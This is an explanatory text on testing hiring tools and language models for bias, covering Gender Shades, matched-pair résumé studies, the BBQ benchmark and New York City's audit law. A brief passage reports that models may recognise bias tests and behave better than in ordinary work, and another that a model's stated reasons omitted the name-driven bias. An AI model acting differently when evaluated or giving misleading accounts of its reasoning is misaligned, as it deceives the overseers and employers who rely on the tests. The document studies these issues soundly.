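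In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Significance shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap, not that the gap is big enough to matter. With 100,000 people in each group, for example, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, though the impact ratio is 0.99.

### Gender Shades

The best-known test of overlapping groups is *Gender Shades* (2018) by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained few women with darker skin. In one, IJB-A, they made up 4.4% of about 500 people, or roughly 22.

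Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, including about 270 women with darker skin. They assigned sex from names, titles, pronouns and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin types. These labels record how other people see someone. They are reasonable for testing software that also classifies people by appearance, but would not suit a test about how people identify.

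The products made these shares of errors in 2017:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| People with darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

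Testing sex and skin type separately would have revealed a problem but misidentified the people it affected. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for people with darker skin, but it was wrong about fewer than 1% of the men in that group.

Chance can't explain these gaps. The 95% interval for Microsoft's error rate on women with darker skin runs from about 16% to 26%. If the test had included only 22 such women, the interval would have run from about 9% to 41%. Microsoft's system made no errors on about 385 men with lighter skin, but the 95% interval for its long-run error rate on that group still extends to about 1%.

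Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for women with darker skin had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group, and neither made any errors on men with lighter skin. Publicity probably led the three original companies to improve, since they had known about the results for months and the other two had not been tested. But the second test used the same photographs, so it could not show how far the improvement extended to other pictures.

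Amazon correctly objected that judging someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Error rates from one task don't carry over to the other. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, it found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, though the disparity varied widely between algorithms.

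### How quickly groups shrink

Buolamwini and Gebru could choose whom to include in their test, but an employer has to work with whoever applies. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, half of them women, 12% Black, 20% aged 50 or over and 10% disabled, and that these characteristics are unrelated. The applicants would include 60 Black women, of whom 12 would be aged 50 or over, and about one of those 12 would also be disabled.

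Comparing a small group with a much larger one reduces the number of people needed in the small group, because the larger group's selection rate is known almost exactly. Detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40% with 80% power then takes about 190 people in the smaller group instead of 385. But the employer would still need about 16,000 applicants to get 190 Black women aged 50 or over.

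Combining protected attributes creates more groups with fewer people in each. Two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, two age bands and two disability categories make 56 groups. If an evaluator uses inferred race, any labeling errors put people in the wrong group, and a few such errors can change the selection rate of a group of 12.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If a tool treats everyone alike and an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a result counts only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is 0.005 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to find. Detecting a gap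 between rates of 50% and 40% then requires about 650 people per group instead of 385.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bommasani and colleagues used on the pymetrics data, is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. The evaluator sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/10, the second with 0.05 × 2/10 and so on. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and flags it along with every smaller one. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.012, 0.019, 0.04 and five above 0.2. The evaluator would flag five groups without a correction and one with the Bonferroni correction. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the evaluator would flag four.

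Bonferroni suits a test in which a single false finding of bias would do serious harm, such as one used as evidence in a lawsuit. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for deciding which groups to examine further. A company that wants to find no bias can exploit either correction by adding irrelevant comparisons, which usually makes it harder for the important ones to reach statistical significance. The evaluator should therefore list the comparisons in the plan before seeing any results.

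Corrections guard against false alarms, so they don't support a claim that every group fares equally well. That claim requires each group's interval to lie above the chosen limit, and even a tool that treats all groups equally will often fail this test for at least one group. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent comparisons, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all. Few employers will ever have enough data to make such a claim about 56 groups.

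An employer can enlarge small groups by combining several months of decisions from the same use case. A vendor can recruit extra test subjects from them, as Buolamwini and Gebru in effect did. Evaluators can also use statistical models that pull a small group's result toward the rate expected from larger groups. Suppose a tool passes two of 12 older Black women (17%), and the results for women, Black people and older people suggest a rate of 40%. If the evaluator gives that expected rate the weight of 20 applicants, the estimate becomes (2 + 8)/(12 + 20), or 31%. If the tool passed 200 of 1,200 such women, the same method would give 17%, because the data would outweigh the expected rate.

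Such a model reduces the number of alarming results due to chance, but it assumes that small groups resemble the larger groups they overlap with. That assumption did not hold for women with darker skin in *Gender Shades*. An evaluator who uses one should therefore publish the raw counts beside the model's estimates. For a group of 12, the evaluator will usually have to report that there isn't enough data to draw a conclusion.

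## Changing only the protected attribute: matched-pair tests

In a matched-pair test, an evaluator gives a system two inputs that differ only in the signal of a protected attribute, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the decisions. Because the evaluator writes both inputs, the test can be used when a group has too few real applicants to measure, and it requires no records of anyone's race. It also requires no recorded outcomes, because the two applicants are equally qualified by design.

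### From human employers to language models

Economists developed the method to test human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the gap was 2.1 points.

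Linguists have a similar method from the 1960s, the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge recordings of one speaker using different accents or languages. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted it for language models by giving them paired texts in African American English and Standard American English. Some pairs had the same meaning, which made the comparison stricter. Others also differed in content, which is more realistic because speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

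Matched pairs suit language models because the data usually used to test for bias are missing. A bank testing a credit model has data on past applicants and, for some of them, repayment records. A general-purpose language model may rank CVs for a recruiter and then advise a landlord, so there is no fixed pool of applicants from which to calculate selection rates, and often nobody records whether its advice was right.

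Language models are also easy to test at scale. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) planned 1.49 million requests to five models, about 18 times the number of applications in the large field experiment. Writing the pairs is the slow part. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that developers retrain models too often for anyone to build dozens of matched résumés by hand each time, and proposes software to generate them.

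### A test of 14 models, step by step

Gao and colleagues copied the design of the large field experiment:

1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs.
2. For each job, they created four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.
3. They told a model to act as a hiring manager and gave it one applicant at a time. The model had to answer yes or no to a telephone interview.
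4. They counted the pairs in which the two answers differed.

Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of them. It chose only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

Pairs with matching answers contribute nothing to the gap. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, therefore uses only the two kinds of mismatch, b and c:

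χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is about 186.

Pairing lets an evaluator detect much smaller gaps. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 applicants with white names and 480 of 1,000 with Black names. If the 2,000 applicants were unrelated, a z-test would give 0.9, well short of significance. If they formed 1,000 matched pairs, and the tool passed only the white-named applicant in 30 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10, McNemar's test would give 9.0, which is significant.

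Gao and colleagues also compared men with women. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points in favour of Black names | 0.18 points in favour of women (not significant after correction) |
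| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 points in favour of Black names (not significant after correction) | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. But the evidence for a reversal is weak, because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. The study also used a single prompt, so an employer who gave a model different instructions might get different results.

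### What changing a name leaves out

A matched-pair test can show unequal treatment, which selection rates alone cannot. The two applicants have the same qualifications, so a consistent gap must come from the signal of the protected attribute. But the test misses disparities caused by real differences between applicants. The pymetrics models scored only gameplay, so changing the name on an application would not have changed any decision. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found that about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. An employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record would also pass a test that changes only names.

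An evaluator can change more than the name. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes checking real decisions one at a time. The software replaces a person's protected attributes and their known proxies with the values of the advantaged group, then scores the person again. Suppose the pass mark is 60. If an applicant's score rises from 52 to 63, the original values kept that person from getting an interview. If another applicant's score also rises 11 points, from 30 to 41, that person is still rejected. Reviewers with little time can begin with the cases where the decision changes.

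Barach tested the method on the Adult Income and COMPAS data, not on real hiring software. In the Adult data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. The 55% figure overstates how well the method works, because Barach counts people as harmed only if the same rescoring reverses their result.

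Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but did not produce parity. Barach had classed education, weekly hours and type of employer as merit and left them unchanged, although they also carry information about protected attributes. Before a matched-pair test begins, someone has to decide which features a fair employer may use, and the test does not detect disparity that arises through those features. An employer therefore needs selection rates for real applicants as well as a matched-pair test.

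### Realistic details can bring bias back

Early experiments suggested that bias in language models could be remedied simply by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works mainly in simple tests. They changed the names on real résumés from IT workers and tried four warnings against bias. They then added details that an employer might include, such as a description of the company from Meta's careers page.

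| What GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini received, besides a résumé and a warning | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|
| Nothing more; answer yes or no | Close to zero |
| Meta's company description; answer yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's company description; explain, then answer | None measurable |
| The same, with an order to accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |

The versions were Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, except in the last row. There, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Among the open models, Mistral Small 24B's gap changed most, from 2 points to 11. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

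A recruiter who reads the models' stated reasons for a rejection would see no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or sex in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy for models whose internals they could edit. They located the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes Black from white names and held it at the midpoint between the two, which kept every gap below 2.5 points. An employer who rents a closed model from its developer cannot do this.

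Even these tests left out detailed job descriptions, which real recruiters would almost always supply. The model may behave differently with them, so it is safest for an employer to test the exact instructions, job description and documents that the tool will use.

### The answer depends on what the model has to produce

Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation. They ran each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

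Part of that gap comes from wording other than the name. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these terms. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version received a higher estimate from three of four models acting as recruiters, but from only one of four acting as senior experts. Where they could detect an effect from these changes, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

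The direction of the bias can depend on the task. In the test by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B advanced women more often than men, but models from the same two families estimated higher salaries for men in the test by Keita and colleagues. The two studies used different résumés and prompts, so the comparison is not exact. Still, an employer who uses a model both to screen applicants and to suggest their pay would need to test both uses.

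Tests of spoken language show a similar pattern. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examined how three speech models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, responded to different accents. When the researchers had each response rated separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, accent made no significant difference across 2,880 ratings. Many ratings were 3, so the scale may have hidden small differences. In direct comparisons of two responses, those given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost overall to responses for every other accent.

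Accent bias also varies by task. On one set of recordings, *VIBE* (2026) measured an average bias of 8.25 when audio models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The lower figure is mildly reassuring for employers, although the recordings came from only 24 speakers. Real speech also weakens the match, because two people reading the same sentence differ in more than accent.

Some apparent biases disappear under closer examination. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran, following a plan written in advance, changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them affected the results about as much as the demographic signals did.

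### Neutral because it cannot judge

A model that gives everyone the same score will pass any matched-pair test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* looked for this problem in 13 versions of eight free chatbots in 2025. The test used three fictitious résumés, each with 18 different names and with no name. Grok 3 appeared to be among the fairest. On the résumés of a finance manager and a human resources manager, its average score was the same for every group.

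A second experiment checked whether the chatbots could tell a suitable applicant from an unsuitable one. For a job in human resources, GPT-4o scored a human resources manager 83 out of 100, a call-centre manager 61 and a finance manager 24. Grok 3 scored the same three applicants 92, 92 and 89.

The third experiment used two résumés from service industry workers who had applied to be a director of finance. One contained financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave that résumé 92 and the one without those terms 15. The model could reject an applicant, but it seemed to be matching vocabulary. An evaluator can catch this by including pairs that should receive different scores as well as pairs that should receive the same score.

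Removing the name did not always produce a neutral baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the least qualified applicant 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whatever race or sex the name suggested. An evaluator who compared only Black names with the anonymous version would have mistaken this general penalty for racial bias.

### General benchmarks

Developers often report results from a general benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can put to any model. One of the best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes BBQ's 58,492 multiple-choice questions, which cover nine characteristics, including age, race and disability, and two combinations of them.

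A question in this style might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old setting up a printer, then ask who struggled. The text does not give the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". A second version adds that the 25-year-old had to ask for help, which tests whether the model answers correctly when a stated fact contradicts the stereotype.

For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage that go against the stereotype. If a model answers 1,000 questions with 960 unknowns, 30 stereotyped answers and 10 opposite ones, its score is 3 − 1, or 2 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that picks answers at random scores about zero, although it gets two-thirds of the questions wrong. *Beyond Bias Scores* calls this kind of result vacuous neutrality.

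BBQ scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that researchers calculate the scores in different ways and rarely check whether a model gives the same answers twice. For example, a model that scores 6 on age and −6 on religion averages 0 if the signs are kept and 6 if they are ignored. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), which ran BBQ on recent models including GPT-5.5, ignores the signs and asks each model each question once.

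There is little evidence that BBQ scores predict a model's bias on other tasks. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared models' BBQ scores with the bias in text the models wrote about similar ambiguous situations. In English the two were unrelated. In Korean, models with higher BBQ bias scores showed slightly less bias in their writing. Sorokovikova and colleagues, as cited by Keita and colleagues, studied three tasks and found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations.

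These studies compared one artificial task with another, so they can't show how well BBQ predicts disparities among real applicants. But they give buyers good reason to test a system on their own prompts and documents instead of relying on a BBQ score. A developer can still use the benchmark as an inexpensive check that a new version is no worse than the last.

### Can anyone change only race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have criticised the idea that an experiment can change a person's race and nothing else. The objection runs roughly as follows:

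1. A matched-pair test measures the effect of race only if the tester can change an applicant's race and keep everything else about the applicant the same.
2. Race is a social position. Where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them are part of what race is in a given society, as well as effects of it.
3. A tester who changes a name and keeps the rest of the résumé has therefore altered one small part of race and held other parts fixed.
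4. So a gap between the two decisions is not the effect of race, and the absence of a gap doesn't show that race made no difference.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* cites Drage and Mackereth, who argue that vendors misunderstand race and gender when they claim to have removed them from an AI system.

The difficulty is easiest to see with a signal other than a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and others listed Emory University, which is also in Atlanta and has mostly white students. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Race could be the reason, but the colleges may also differ in prestige or academic focus. Keeping the college fixed avoids that problem but ignores one way employers learn about race.

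Defenders of the method can reject the first premise by making a narrower claim, that the test measures how a system responds to a signal. An employer who calls back Emily but not Lakisha has treated two equally qualified applicants differently, whatever race is. This answers the first half of the conclusion but not the second, because a tool can pass every name test and still disadvantage a group through its members' schools, addresses or work histories.

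A narrower version of the objection, that names also signal social class, is harder to dismiss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites Gaddis's finding that people see a name as less strongly Black or white if it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. A model that marks down some Black names may be reacting partly to signs of poverty.

To reduce this problem, Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group, so no single name could dominate the result. They also checked which group the models inferred from the complete résumés. Four models identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but they recognised the white versions only 8% of the time and usually answered that they couldn't tell. Comparisons with the white versions are therefore closer to comparing résumés that signal a race or ethnicity with résumés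 that don't.

A better design varies race and prestige separately. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports on an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, who wrote 260 sets of sentences in four kinds of English: Standard American, African American, Standard Nigerian and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Earlier studies compared only the first two varieties, which differ in both prestige and the race associated with them. With all four, a model that reacts to prestige should mark down Pidgin much more than Standard Nigerian English, while one that reacts to race should mark down both.

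Stating an applicant's race outright would remove most of the ambiguity about class. But few real applicants state their race, and a model may be more careful when race is explicit. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models that passed explicit tests of bias still relied on stereotypes when choosing between two candidates.

### Wording, random variation and models that recognise a test

The result of a matched-pair test can change with the wording of the request, as Vladimirova and colleagues found when they switched between stories and memos. One study that Keita and colleagues cite tried 820 templates for a hiring email and found that acceptance rates varied across them. An evaluator should test several reasonable wordings, report the range of results and list every wording used, for instance on a Fairness Card. If the employer always uses the same prompt, the result for that prompt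 matters most.

Models can also give different answers to the same request. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, the scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to one anonymous résumé had a standard deviation equal to 29.5% of their average. Suppose a model reverses its decision on 4% of identical requests. In 1,000 pairs, it would give about 40 mismatched decisions even if it ignored names, with about 20 favouring each group. An evaluator would be wrong to report these as 40 cases of discrimination, because mismatches are evidence of bias only if they favour one group more often than the other.

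Random variation is a bigger problem for audits of individual decisions, because a single reversal may happen by chance. The evaluator can send each version of the application several times and compare the averages. Gao and colleagues chose a setting that makes a model pick its most likely answer, which removes most of the variation. The test should use the same setting as the employer's tool, even if it differs from theirs.

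A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it does in ordinary work. If it sees two résumés in one conversation that differ only in the name, the purpose is obvious. BBQ has been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its questions. The results of Karvonen and Marks are consistent with models recognising tests, since the models behaved best in the simplest and most artificial setting. But the added details could have changed the decisions for other reasons, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish these explanations.

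An evaluator can make a test harder for the tool to recognise by using real documents, putting each version in a separate session and mixing the pairs into the tool's normal workload, as long as no fictitious applicant takes a real person's place. If the gap between versions is larger in this test than in a stand-alone one, the stand-alone result is a poor guide to how the tool treats applicants.

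## What the law accepts as a bias evaluation

New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to have an independent auditor report selection rates and impact ratios once a year. Employers don't have to run a matched-pair test, find out which applicants were qualified or calculate a confidence interval. They must publish the selection rates and impact ratios, which gives outsiders a rare chance to see what companies produce when a bias evaluation is compulsory. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the published audits they could find and concluded in *Auditing the Audits* that even those that follow the rules are incomplete tests of bias.

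### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

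If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor does this for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit contains 23 impact ratios. The summary must also give the size of each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know.

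The law does not require tests for bias by age, disability or pregnancy, so an employer whose tool rejects nearly everyone over 50 could publish an audit in which every impact ratio is 1. Groves and colleagues studied the rule-making and found that industry lobbying helped keep these characteristics out (cited in Gerchick and colleagues).

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. In one of the city's invented examples, an employer scores 168 people for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The ratio for white people is 0.58. The employer would comply with the law by publishing these figures, and could keep using the tool unless doing so broke another law. The groups are so small that a 95% confidence interval for the 0.33 ratio would run from roughly 0.12 to 0.92, but the rules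 do not require an interval.

In the city's other example, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules let the auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, if the summary includes the reason, the group's size and its selection rate. This exception is statistically reasonable, since 17 people are too few to support a conclusion, but it also means that the smallest groups learn little from the audit.

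A more serious fault is that the scoring rate uses the median as its threshold, and few employers do. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online assessment and 50 of each score above the median. The official impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio at that threshold is 4% divided by 16%, or 0.25, but the rules do not require an auditor to calculate it.

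### What employers published

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues searched company websites for 18 months. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits published by early November 2024. They counted the results for each combination of tool and position type as one audit. Some organisations had overwritten the old audit by posting the new year's audit at the same web address. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

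In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit with many groups has many chances to produce a low ratio, so this figure does not show that half the tools discriminate. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one ratio that low.

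Every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown as a separate set of results and found that 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if chance in small groups explained many of them.

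About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the source for the rest. The city allows test data only when there are too few real records for "a statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the rules do not define. One auditor made up applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator. Random scores tend to produce impact ratios near 1 in large groups whatever the real tool does, so such an audit provides no evidence about the tool. In another audit, every group in the test data had the same selection rate.

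Real records can mislead too, because auditors may pool them. Under the city's rules, an employer with three years of its own data can still rely on an audit of many employers' applicants, as long as it contributed its records. The position-level results for pymetrics showed how much a pooled ratio can hide. Readers of the New York audits often couldn't tell how many of the applicants, if any, had applied to the employer that posted the report. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and these audits appeared to contain some of the same results.

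In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the type of job, and in 86% they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 results came from a new model or from different applicants. In 54% of the audits, some impact ratios were above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the city's definition requires. Some tables gave selection rates that did not match the counts printed beside them.

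Companies still drew strong conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green on a dashboard. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

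### How far missing data could change a result

In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and in several audits these people were the majority. The auditor has to report their number but leaves them out of the calculations, so Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much including them could change the results.

Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, an impact ratio of 0.90, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Women's selection rate would be lowest if all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, and highest if all 50 were women whom it passed. In general, if a group has n known members, of whom s passed, and x people are missing, then

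**s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)**

Gerchick and colleagues divide both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group, here the men's 50%. They also try a milder assumption, that the missing people are split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

| Assumption about the 50 missing people | Lowest rate for women | Highest rate for women | Range of the impact ratio |
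|---|---|---|---|
| All are women | 45 of 150 (30%) | 95 of 150 (63%) | 0.60 to 1.27 |
| Half are women | 45 of 125 (36%) | 70 of 125 (56%) | 0.72 to 1.12 |

The first row isn't quite the worst case, because the method holds the men's rate at 50%. If 38 of the missing people were women whom the tool rejected and 12 were men whom it passed, the ratio would be 0.59.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method wherever an audit gave the number of missing people. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but for 70% of those, the lower limit was below 0.8. Under the milder assumption, the figure was 28%. The missing people could have overturned these reassuring results, but they didn't necessarily do so. A tool is very unlikely to reject every applicant who leaves a question blank. But Gerchick and colleagues also doubt the milder assumption, because research on demographic surveys suggests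 that people who don't answer differ from those who do.

An auditor can narrow the range with almost no extra work, because the employer knows what the tool decided about each of the 50 people even though it doesn't know their sex. If 25 of them passed, the 50 cannot all be women the tool rejected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of people whose group is unknown, though the law does not require them to.

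### Employers who publish nothing

Under New York City's law, an employer decides for itself whether its tool needs an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can therefore reasonably decide that the law does not apply.

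Applicants can't see the weights, so when they find no audit on a company's website, they can't tell whether the company has no such tool, has one that falls outside the definition, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and concluded that no one could tell from such low numbers how many employers were violating the law.

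Employers with bad results have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. The penalty for using a tool without an audit is at most $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so the total could reach about $546,000 in a year, but only if the city enforces the law. When Gerchick and colleagues wrote, they knew of no case in which it had.

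In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication.

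Several of the 17 could belong to one company, and nobody has confirmed them. But researchers had chosen the 32 companies because they had published audits, so neither review could have caught an employer that published nothing. Complaints were unlikely to expose those employers either. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline posing as complainants, most of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

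The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more thoroughly with help from the city's technology office. But it refused to look for violators before receiving complaints, or to commit to investigating all 17 cases. Timko and Schmidt expect firmer enforcement and advise employers to prepare for it. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has a financial interest in that advice. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the City of New York has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

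### The four-fifths rule in federal law

New York's impact ratio comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which also contain the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines built on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. The Court ruled that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, even without proof that the company intended to discriminate.

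In 1991 Congress wrote this kind of claim into the statute. A lawsuit has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

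A ratio below four-fifths is evidence only at the first step of a disparate impact case. With the hiring tool whose impact ratio is 0.76, a rejected applicant from group B would have to show that the tool caused the gap, and not the recruiters who used it. The employer could answer with a validation study showing, for example, that people with higher scores do the job better. The applicant might then point to another tool that predicts performance just as well and passes more of group B.

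On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, rejected the Guidelines in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The chair of the EEOC had asked for its opinion. The Office argues that the Guidelines threaten employers with liability for unequal results regardless of their intent, which pushes them to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII.

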